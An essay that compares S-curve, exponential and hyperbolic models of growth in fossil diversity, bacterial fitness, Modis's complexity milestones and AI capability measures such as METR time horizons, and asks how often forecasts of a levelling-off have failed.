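Falling costs should have made forecasters more cautious. Under Wright's law, solar panels get cheaper as more are produced, and lower prices attract more buyers, which leads to more production. When Nagy and colleagues made their forecast in 2013, solar costs had recently risen. Like industry experts, they treated the rise as a temporary departure from the trend.

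United Nations population forecasters made a similar mistake with birth rates. In countries where birth rates were falling, they repeatedly predicted that the decline would slow, but each time it continued. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* acknowledges that birth rates must eventually stop falling, and suggests this may have happened in South Korea in 2025.

Modis made an error of this kind in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, the figure in the US is now about 92% and still rising. Internet use should be an easy case, because it can't exceed 100% and adoption spreads from person to person. Modis presented the forecast as notional and warned that later data could change it.

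These examples don't show how often such forecasts fail. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* chose its cases because they were embarrassing, and correct forecasts of a trend's end attract less attention.

Hubbert's forecast for American oil did attract attention. In 1956 he predicted that US production would peak between 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970, though his forecast for the world peak was too early. US production then stayed below its 1970 level for more than 40 years, until fracking in shale raised it to new records in the late 2010s. This was a second curve, which Hubbert had not predicted.

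Kurzweil's forecast that Moore's law would end by 2019 is harder to judge. He expected transistors to be only a few atoms wide by then, too small to keep shrinking in the same way. Burg and Ausubel found that the shrinking had slowed markedly since 2000, although every yearly record from 1999 on was still above their exponential trend. Yet EEJournal reports that a later Intel manufacturing process, Intel 4, fits twice as many transistors into each square millimetre as its predecessor, Intel 7. That doubling could be the start of the next wave, which Burg and Ausubel thought was due, or a late gain from the last one. A typical wave multiplied density by ten or more, so it will take several more doublings to show whether a new wave has begun.

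## Nested S-curves in the history of life and civilisation

Burg and Ausubel used transistor counts, which anyone can check. Some research on much longer histories also uses counts or measurements, such as the number of animal families in the fossil record. Other studies start from a list of the most important events since the Big Bang, or since people first used fire, and look for an S-curve in the lengths of time between them.

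### Three waves of marine animals

Between 1978 and 1984, the palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski developed a model of how the number of marine animal families changed over the past half billion years. A family is a group of related genera, and a genus is a group of related species. *A kinetic model of Phanerozoic taxonomic diversity. III* (Sepkoski, 1984) divided the animals into a Cambrian, a Paleozoic and a Modern fauna, which flourished one after another. Trilobites, for example, belong to the Cambrian fauna.

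Each fauna follows a version of Verhulst's equation:

dNᵢ/dt = rᵢNᵢ(1 − N/Kᵢ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of families in one fauna, and N is the total for all three. Each fauna has its own growth rate rᵢ and ceiling Kᵢ, but crowding from all three faunas slows its growth.

Suppose an older fauna has a ceiling of 400 families and a newer one has a ceiling of 1,000. When the total reaches 400, the older fauna stops growing, while the newer one still grows at 60% of its full rate. When the total reaches 600, the older fauna is shrinking at half its full growth rate. If nothing interferes, the newer fauna eventually replaces the older one and reaches 1,000 families. A fauna with a high ceiling can still take a long time to become common if it starts slowly, and Sepkoski gave the Modern fauna an initial growth rate only about a fifth of the Paleozoic fauna's.

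These are successive S-curves, but each new curve pushes the old one down. They are not strictly nested, because no larger curve limits the series. The total levels off at the last fauna's ceiling, and a fourth fauna with a higher ceiling could start it growing again.

Sepkoski represented mass extinctions as short periods in which extinction rates rose or ceilings on diversity fell. In the model, diversity then drops exponentially and recovers along an S-curve. With mass extinctions included, the model fitted the fossil record well, including the long decline of the Paleozoic fauna's survivors. Sepkoski concluded that many of the large patterns in the record follow from a few parameters.

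A good fit is less impressive if the model's parameters come from the curve they are meant to explain. The palaeontologist Steven Stanley points out in *An Exponential Pattern for Diversification of Marine Animal Taxa* that Sepkoski chose the growth rates that gave the best fit. Sepkoski also set the Modern fauna's ceiling at the diversity recorded for the last few million years, although diversity had been rising persistently until then. Diversity in the model levels off at about its present level because Sepkoski assumed that it would.

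### Does marine diversity have a ceiling?

Stanley tested the logistic model by plotting the Paleozoic fauna's percentage growth against total diversity, as with the bacteria in the flask. Stanley used counts of genera, which show changes in more detail than counts of families, and left out intervals with mass extinctions. The logistic model predicts that percentage growth falls as diversity rises, but in the remaining intervals the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.084, and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

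The number of genera grew faster early in the Ordovician period, about 480 million years ago, and during recoveries from two mass extinctions. A logistic model also predicts fast growth when diversity is well below its limit. But once there were more than 600 genera, the growth rate in these periods didn't depend on diversity either. Stanley suggests that a shortage of predators may explain some of the fast recoveries.

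Stanley's own model is exponential growth interrupted by mass extinctions. The Modern fauna grew by about 1.1% per million years in both the Paleozoic and the Mesozoic, doubling roughly every 63 million years. The simulation follows the genus counts closely, but Stanley put in the mass extinctions at their recorded size and used separate growth rates for recoveries and for a long ice age. Some of the match is therefore built in, as it was for Sepkoski. The absence of a slowdown in the growth plot is better evidence for exponential growth.

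The fossil record could also exaggerate recent growth, because younger rocks may preserve more animals. In addition, palaeontologists count a living genus as present from its first known fossil to today, even in intervals where nobody has found it. They call the resulting bias the "pull of the Recent", and Stanley cites work that found it to be small.

Other researchers have looked for a ceiling on diversity in smaller areas. *Post-extinction recovery of the Phanerozoic oceans and biodiversity hotspots* explains that if a ceiling exists, a region's diversity should stay stable once the region is full. If there is no ceiling, regions that have had longer to produce new species should have more of them. *Diversity partitioning in Phanerozoic benthic marine communities* compared the diversity of local communities with that of the larger rock formations containing them. The two rose together,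 with no sign that local habitats were filling up.

*Unravelling the drivers of marine biodiversity across the Phanerozoic* supports the other side with a recent simulation in which the environment sets how many species the ocean can hold, and diversity stays close to that changing limit. The simulation reproduces the main trends without modelling mass extinctions. But simulated diversity levels off at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, while the fossil index keeps rising. Either the simulation is missing something, or older rocks have preserved fewer of their species.

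The dispute is hard to settle with diversity curves alone. According to *Trophic and tectonic limits to the global increase of marine invertebrate diversity*, models with and without a ceiling all predict that diversity will follow the food supply. If food keeps increasing, the ceiling rises, and diversity can grow for a very long time without a plateau. The number of waves is also uncertain. *A multiscale view of the Phanerozoic fossil record reveals the three major biotic transitions* notes that Sepkoski's three faunas describe long parts of the Mesozoic poorly, and raises the question of whether the animals that spread from the mid-Cretaceous onwards form a separate fauna.

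### Bacteria whose gains keep shrinking

The biologist Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment avoids most of these problems, because his team can measure the same thing repeatedly under constant conditions. It follows 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid with a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample that they can revive later. To measure fitness, they grow evolved bacteria and a reference strain in the same flask and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's.

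If a mutant in this experiment grows slightly faster than the rest, the ratio of mutants to non-mutants should rise exponentially, so the mutant's share should follow a logistic S-curve up to 100%. The experiment can show the cumulative effect of a long series of such takeovers.

In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues compared two formulas for average fitness over 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted versions, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

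- a hyperbola, w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431), which has a ceiling of 1.70
- a power law, w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950, which has no ceiling

This power law rises, unlike the ones for learning curves, but its gains also get smaller over time. Both the hyperbola and the power law fit the data well, though the power law fit better. At 50,000 generations they still give similar fitness values, 1.64 for the hyperbola and 1.70 for the power law. The difference was clearer in forecasts. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola underestimated later improvement, while the power law predicted it accurately.

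Lenski and colleagues then tested both formulas on new data. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The other three populations no longer suited the standard test.

| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
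| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The hyperbola was clearly wrong. Even the power law was somewhat too low, though only with marginal significance (p = 0.035). The gain was slightly larger in the second interval than in the first, but the populations varied too much to tell whether the slowdown had paused.

Cells can't divide infinitely fast, so fitness must have a ceiling, but the power law doesn't help to locate it. The law predicts that fitness will reach twice the ancestor's after about 286,000 generations, or 118 years of daily transfers, and three times after about 20 million generations, or more than 8,000 years. Lenski and colleagues note that even its forecasts for millions of generations ahead imply growth rates that some other bacteria achieve.

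Wiser and colleagues had also shown that a power law could arise because beneficial mutations help less in bacteria that are already fit, and because lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, which slows the spread of each. However, *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve alone is barely enough to distinguish between explanations, including some in which mutations don't affect each other directly. The power law may extend beyond bacteria, since Wiser's doctoral thesis (2015) reports the same pattern in Avida, a computer system in which self-copying programs evolve.

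One population also evolved the ability to live on a second food, citrate, which the researchers add to the liquid for another purpose and which the ancestor couldn't use in these conditions. After that, the standard fitness test no longer worked for this population. A forecast based on glucose alone would have left out this kind of change.

### Modis's curve of complexity

No one has an agreed way to measure the complexity of the whole universe, or of a civilisation. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tried to infer it from the timing of important events. He defined an event's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next event. He then assumed that all the events on his list were equally important, which gives

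complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

On this definition, the invention of writing has greater "complexity" than the first cities if the next milestone followed it sooner. The formula uses no other information about either event. "Complexity" is therefore the inverse of the gap between milestones, and a forecast of slowing complexity is a forecast of longer gaps.

Modis combined 302 dates from 13 lists into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to a cluster around 1995 that includes the internet. He plotted the complexity added by each milestone against its number in the sequence. If total complexity follows a logistic curve, these additions should rise to a peak at the curve's midpoint and then fall. The fit put the midpoint at milestone 27.89, or about 1990.

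An exponential fitted the milestones almost as well as the logistic. On Modis's chi-squared test, random scatter would produce a fit at least this poor about 70% of the time if the logistic were right and about 30% if the exponential were, so the test rules out neither. The two curves separate only near the end of the timeline. Of the 12 lists by other people, only the astronomer Carl Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its calendar format made the timing unreliable. Modis added a list of his own partly for this reason. He also had to assign arbitrary margins of error to the most recent milestones.

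He then drew seven smaller S-curves inside the large one, with names such as "Hominization", "Civilization" and "Scientific". The last begins around the Renaissance, has its midpoint near the steam engine and levels off around 1900. Modis drew them by eye because each had too few data points to fit a curve.

The large curve shows accumulated complexity, while the small ones show how much each milestone adds, on a logarithmic scale. The small curves therefore don't add up to the large one, and the ceiling of a small curve is a maximum pace of change. Modis expected the next step to be downward, after seven steps up.

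### What happened to the forecasts

Modis's two curves gave very different dates for the next milestones. The table also includes a later fit from *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025).

| Fit | Next three milestones |
|---|---|
| 2002, exponential | 2008, 2015, 2018 |
| 2002, logistic | 2038, 2083, 2152 |
| 2025, logistic | 2052, 2092, 2163 |

Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, noted that none of the three milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared. He took this as confirmation that there is no need to expect a singularity, a point at which change becomes almost infinitely fast. He also moved the next logistic milestone from 2038 to around 2033. The five-year difference matches counting the original forecast's 38 years from the last milestone, in 1995, instead of from 2000.

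In 2025 Modis counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone. It came a decade earlier than his revised forecast and 15 years earlier than his original one. The gap since 1995 was 28 years, about twice the 13 years the exponential predicted but much less than the 38 the logistic predicted.

The early arrival also contradicts the forecast of a slowdown. On the 2002 curve, gaps between milestones would shrink to about 38 years at the peak and then lengthen. The 1995 milestone came after a gap of 28 years, so by Modis's own measure it added about a third more complexity than the curve's maximum and set a new record for the pace of change.

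The later fit, which covers 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to AI, accommodates this result. Its ceiling for total complexity is 41% higher than in 2002, and its midpoint has moved from about 1990 to roughly 2016. The new curve may still be right, but both fits placed the midpoint near the time they were made, as early logistic fits to COVID-19 infections did.

*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reports a fit with R² = 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. This is less convincing than it sounds, because the first eight milestones add very little compared with the later ones. The last four of the 13 fitted points account for nearly all the variation, and the curve has three adjustable parameters. Modis calls the milestone method a heuristic.

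He also gives a reason, independent of the curve, to expect a peak. World population growth peaked in 1997 by his estimate, and people start adding to complexity roughly 25 years after they are born. He draws on the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a declining population would produce less innovation. The mechanism is plausible, but two curves that each rise once and peak 25 years apart are weak evidence that one causes the other.

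### Nested stages without dates

LePoire's *Expansion and Integration Phases in the Major Stages of Big History* describes life, humans and civilisation as three logistic developments. Each begins with rapid expansion into a new niche, followed by a slower period of integration that sets up the next development. For example, life spread around the Earth before primates appeared. Primates then left the forests, and their human descendants developed tools and language and eventually settled in farming villages.

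This scheme, like Modis's, tracks the growth of complexity. *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity* identifies energy flow as an important driver of that growth. Energy use is at least measurable, so a researcher could check whether it slows between stages. But the sequence of stages alone doesn't specify when the next slowdown should happen, so the scheme can't be disproved by a slowdown failing to arrive by a particular date.

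LePoire's *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* acknowledges that Modis's milestones could be either the first half of a logistic curve or a build-up to a singularity.

### Rival shapes for the same history

The second reading follows from Modis's exponential. Each gap in it is 47% as long as the one before, so all the remaining gaps add up to about 25 years, however many milestones there are. Counted from 1995, the series runs out around 2020. An exponential in the milestone number is therefore much more extreme than an exponential in time. It is hyperbolic growth, and the simplest equation for it is

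dN/dt = aN², which gives N = 1/(a(T − t))

where N goes to infinity at time T. Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the last.

This needs a feedback in which a larger N raises the percentage growth rate as well. *The dynamics of Phanerozoic marine animal diversity agrees with the hyperbolic growth model* proposes one for marine animals, in which more genera make communities more complex and stable, so each genus lasts longer and diversity grows faster. Researchers have now proposed logistic, exponential and hyperbolic explanations for the same half billion years of fossils.

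Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic evolution slowed during the first few billion years after the Big Bang. If so, one S-curve can't describe everything since the Big Bang, because a logistic curve would have been speeding up throughout that period. Modis's newer fits avoid the problem by starting much later, with fire.

In 2000 Hanson proposed a further alternative for economic history, a series of exponential growth modes in which nothing has to level off before the next mode takes over. Suppose an economy of size 100 grows by 0.1% a year, and a new sector of size 1 grows by 3% a year. The new sector overtakes the rest after about 160 years, and total growth speeds up smoothly from near 0.1% to near 3%. Successive S-curves would be a better description only if the older activity slowed as it neared its own limit, and we can't tell from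 a list of milestones whether it did.

### Are recent events just easier to remember?

Recent events are better documented and more familiar than ancient ones, so almost any list of milestones will get more crowded towards the present. Suppose one notable event happens every year, and the chance that a modern list includes it is one divided by its age in years. On average, the list would contain 2.3 events from 10 to 100 years ago, 2.3 from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and 2.3 from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. By Modis's formula, the complexity added per milestone would have risen about tenfold from each period to the next, even though events came at a constant rate. Someone compiling a list the same way in the year 1000 would have found milestones getting more crowded towards that year.

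Critics raised a version of this objection early on, saying that Modis's first list, 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, could be biased. He responded by collecting lists from Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and others, and found that they agreed well. For the 2025 paper he emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. He also repeated the fit using only events that appeared at least twice in his data, and the predicted date of the next milestone moved from 2052 to 2050.

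Agreement between lists reduces the influence of one person's taste, but it can't remove a bias that all the compilers share. The lists also weren't fully independent. Modis's own list drew partly on the other 12, and the scientists who contributed in 2025 each suggested one or two additions after seeing an existing list. Another 25 milestones came from ChatGPT, which learned from the kinds of history that people write.

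The way Modis combined the dates adds to the problem. He sorted them into time intervals that get longer further into the past, and chose the intervals so that each would contain one cluster. This put the milestones closer together towards the present before he fitted any curve.

Some of the acceleration is certainly real. The percentage growth rate of world population rose for centuries until around 1970, and measuring it doesn't require judging which events were important. The objection weakens the evidence from milestones but doesn't affect the population figures.

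A different bias could produce an apparent slowdown at the end of the list. It takes time to see which events mattered, so the last few decades may look emptier now than they will later. A future historian might add the smartphone, which spread quickly after Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. That would split the 28-year gap into gaps of 12 and 16 years, and the first would be close to the 13 years that the exponential predicted. A single addition could therefore change which curve fits better.

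Palaeontologists can measure the pull of the Recent by checking which genera have actual fossils in young rocks. The nearest equivalent for milestones would be to agree in advance on what counts as one. Modis has partly done this by naming bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing as the likely components of the next cluster, around 2050. But these fields are so broad that one of them will probably produce something that looks like a milestone well before then.

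## Whether AI progress since 2019 looks like one S-curve, several or none

Researchers can measure AI progress by giving each new model the same tasks and recording how it does, rather than relying on lists of milestones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes such results, going back to language models from 2019, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Some researchers see exponential growth in these results, and others have fitted S-curves to them.

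### Scores, hours and index points

Ordinary benchmark scores can't show whether AI progress has followed one S-curve, several or none, because they can't exceed 100%. The 2026 essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises four graphs on which the business professor Ethan Mollick had drawn exponential curves through such scores. His curve for GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI's work with that of human experts, doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% in early March 2026, so it would have passed 100% in late April.

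The essay is right that a logistic curve fits these scores better. But its conclusion that AI itself is improving more slowly doesn't follow, because scores flatten near 100% even if the odds of a correct answer keep doubling.

The time horizon has no fixed maximum. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then fits each AI model's chance of success:

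P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

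The horizon h is measured in human working time, and AI models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A longer horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean a longer run, although the essay suggests that longer horizons might only reflect people leaving models running for longer. Extra running time can still help a model solve harder tasks, so part of the growth in h may come from giving models more time on each attempt.

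The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α = 1, a model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and one 3 units above scores 95%. The score flattens, but C can keep rising as long as harder benchmarks are available to measure it.

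Both formulas are logistic curves, but they relate ability to success at one moment, so they would work equally well whether ability rose steadily over the years, sped up or levelled off.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, while the ECI's rise has been closer to linear. The two trends are consistent if each extra ECI point multiplies the time horizon by about the same factor. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither scale measures capability in equal steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined.

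On a logarithmic scale that jump looks more reasonable, at about 1.3 doublings, but doublings aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For these models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

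The scale also determines when an S-curve appears to bend. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon follows a logistic curve, starting at one second and approaching a ceiling of about six hours:

ln h = 10/(1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

where h is in seconds and t is now the date. On the logarithmic scale, growth starts to slow at the midpoint, when the horizon is only 2.5 minutes. In hours, growth keeps speeding up until the horizon reaches 2.5 hours, by which time the logarithm has made 91% of its climb. One person could truthfully say that the midpoint had passed long ago, and another that progress was still accelerating.

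### Counting systems and papers

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* avoids these scales by counting well-known AI systems. It fits three logistic curves to the cumulative total from 1950 to 2023. The curves have midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024, and eventually add 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. The table compares this fit with those of other formulas, and a lower AIC is better.

| Formula | R² | AIC |
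|---|---|---|
| Three logistic curves | 0.9996 | 168.6 |
| Log-periodic power law | 0.9995 | 168.9 |
| One logistic curve | 0.9847 | 371.1 |
| Exponential | 0.9452 | 443.7 |

Three logistic curves fit far better than one logistic curve or an exponential, but only negligibly better than a log-periodic power law, by 0.3 AIC points. That formula comes from research on financial bubbles and describes growth that speeds up, with oscillations, towards a critical date. The paper argues against a technological singularity, but this formula, which describes much more explosive growth, fits the same totals almost as well by AIC. The three logistic curves do have a smaller average percentage error, 3% against 15%.

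The height of the current wave is uncertain too. The researchers also fitted separate curves for systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between them. Those curves add up to about 770 systems in 2023, which matches the curve for the total. But their ceilings add up to about 1,255, while the ceiling of the curve for the total is 1,740.

The forecast that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 follows from the fitted midpoint and steepness. The researchers end each wave two standard deviations after its midpoint, when a logistic curve is at 97% of its ceiling. The fit to AI systems puts that end at 2040, and a second fit, to the number of AI papers on a preprint server between 2008 and 2023, puts it at 2036. The forecast is conditional on no fundamental breakthrough occurring, but the researchers expect one before the wave ends.

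Even a perfect forecast of these totals would not predict capability. A weak chatbot and a model that can do a week's work each count as one system. If developers put their money into fewer, larger models, the number of systems would level off while capability kept growing. Many minor papers would raise the number of papers even if capability had leveled off.

### A midpoint in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted S-curves to METR's time horizons, a measure of capability, for 15 models released between February 2019 and November 2025, each among the best of its time. The midpoint of their single logistic curve was 6 June 2025, about eight months before they published. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as seems likely from the values, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for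 the exponential.

This comparison uses squared error in minutes, which favours the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise that error. METR instead fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve predicts double the horizon for two models whose true horizons are 3 and 150 minutes. The two errors are equal on a logarithmic scale, but in minutes the squared errors are 9 and 22,500, so the second counts 2,500 times as much.

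Results from before 2024 therefore barely affect a fit to raw horizons, which depends almost entirely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues note that progress since September 2024 looks like the nearly straight middle of a logistic curve, but a short stretch of almost any smooth curve looks nearly straight, especially with so few points.

They also fitted a model with separate curves for the two technologies they consider most important:

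h = g₁·b(d)·(1 + g₂·r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is the capability of the base model, and r is the contribution of training in step-by-step reasoning. The constants g₁ and g₂ set the size of each part. For models without reasoning, the r term is zero.

With logistic curves for b and r, the mean squared error was 204. With exponentials it was 2,875, more than eight times the error of METR's plain exponential. The plain exponential is a special case of the model with exponentials, in which reasoning contributes nothing. The more flexible model still did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. The error depends so much on the fitting method that it can't show which shape is right. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't fair.

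The two-part model gave less pessimistic forecasts than the single logistic curve. Its midpoint for base models was 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and its midpoint for reasoning was 6 June 2026. Its forecasts were similar to those of METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off.

The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the aim given in its abstract is still only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile.

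### Past the fitted ceiling

The single logistic curve can be checked against later models. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint, when the curve had just passed half its ceiling. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing close to it can't have a ceiling much above four and a half hours.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
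| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% (METR, 2026), which would put the fitted ceiling at about seven hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), so Opus 4.6 alone didn't quite rule out the curve. Mythos Preview was further above the curve, although METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the new tasks.

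In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update that adds much longer tasks. It puts Astra's time horizon at about a working week and finds that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, a pace of about tenfold a year. Faisal (2026) describes the update's results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, drawing partly on a report by The Information.

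The ceiling of the single logistic curve was therefore far too low. Forecasts from the two-part model and METR's original exponential, which doubled every seven months, were also too low. Doubling at that rate from GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks gives a horizon of about six and a half hours in February 2026, roughly half the estimate for Opus 4.6.

Cotra, who works at METR, had made a similar mistake. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too low. Forecasters who extended the exponential also underestimated progress, but by much less than those who expected a ceiling of a few hours.

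METR's estimate of the pace depends partly on its choice of tasks. The January change shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because estimates of older models' horizons fell and those of newer models rose. The ECI doesn't show a slowdown either. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year.

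Progress on everyday work looks slower. According to the same article, OpenAI's coding agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. If success falls with task length along a logistic curve like METR's, their 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, which is still far below a working week.

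The result is quite different at an 80% success rate, where extending the same curves gives horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes now. This is a long extrapolation from two groups of tasks, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend suggests.

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, while everyday research often depends on context and judgement. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of attempts at writing code for running and serving models. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If the tasks got harder, the success rates understate progress.

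### Four curves through the same results

METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and early data provide little information about the ceiling. So although an S-curve with a low ceiling has failed, the data can't rule out one with a ceiling far above the current level.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that uses data up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, compares a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve as models of how AI ability grows. In its statistical model, an AI model's ability depends on its release date. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, plus a random amount, since tasks of the same length can differ greatly. A straight line in ability therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the length, in hours, of the tasks AI can do.

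All four predicted individual results about equally well when the author left those results out of the fit. The predictive scores differed by at most six points, which the author treats as a tie. The forecasts were far apart:

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
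| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

(The post includes 125 years because some forecasters use it as a threshold for AI that can take over coding.)

The power law could have curved upward or downward, and the data favoured upward, so they did not support a gradual slowdown. The author also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, but the data barely moved the estimated date from where the author's starting assumptions had put it.

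A METR researcher replied that the accelerating and saturating curves would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. The author then included the older models, but the scores still differed by only about three points. None of the four shapes fit a visible change of slope in 2024 well.

Uncertainty about how long the longest tasks take people makes a ceiling even harder to spot. A statistician who works with METR commented that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. The human times for the others were estimates. On some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. The November update adds longer tasks, but it also relies on estimated human times.

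The scores in this comparison also don't test forecasting very well. Leaving out one result on one task still leaves the model's results on many other tasks, which show how capable it is. A harder test is to leave out every model released after a certain date.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used that kind of test on four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight formulas to results up to a certain date, checked their predictions for the following months, and then repeated this with one more result in the fit. It had decided in advance to judge the formulas mainly by their errors over the next six months.

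On the first three measures, the best formula used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test supports a speed-up more strongly than a sharp break. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

The break resembles the start of a new S-curve, since a new method arrived and progress sped up. But a succession of S-curves also requires the old method to level off, and Epoch AI can't show that it did. None of its eight formulas has a ceiling, and a straight line for non-reasoning models doesn't prove that those models weren't slowing down. Developers also train reasoning into the same kind of language model, so it didn't replace the earlier technology as jets replaced propellers. The line for reasoning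 models would have to flatten before anyone could call it an S-curve.

*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 forum post, predicts that the faster growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the main method for training models to reason, uses a sizable share of developers' computing power. For example, if reinforcement learning uses 1% of the total, a developer can increase it fiftyfold by raising its share to half. After that, it can at most double unless the developer buys more computing power. The resulting burst of progress would last only a few years. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, but the predicted period lasts another year.

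The break could partly be an effect of measurement. Lewis points out that researchers released many new benchmarks in 2024, which concentrated on mathematics, coding and other tasks that suit reasoning models. The newer benchmarks also separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The ECI formula is designed to correct for this, but it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape.

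The tasks that determined METR's measurements changed around the same time. The easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly very short, while the rest come mainly from another collection that may separate models more sharply. In 2024, models moved from the easiest quarter to the rest. They also passed through most of the range in which Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult. METR's time horizon estimates rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to about an hour in February 2025, but some of that apparent speed-up was probably easier to achieve than the number of doublings suggests.

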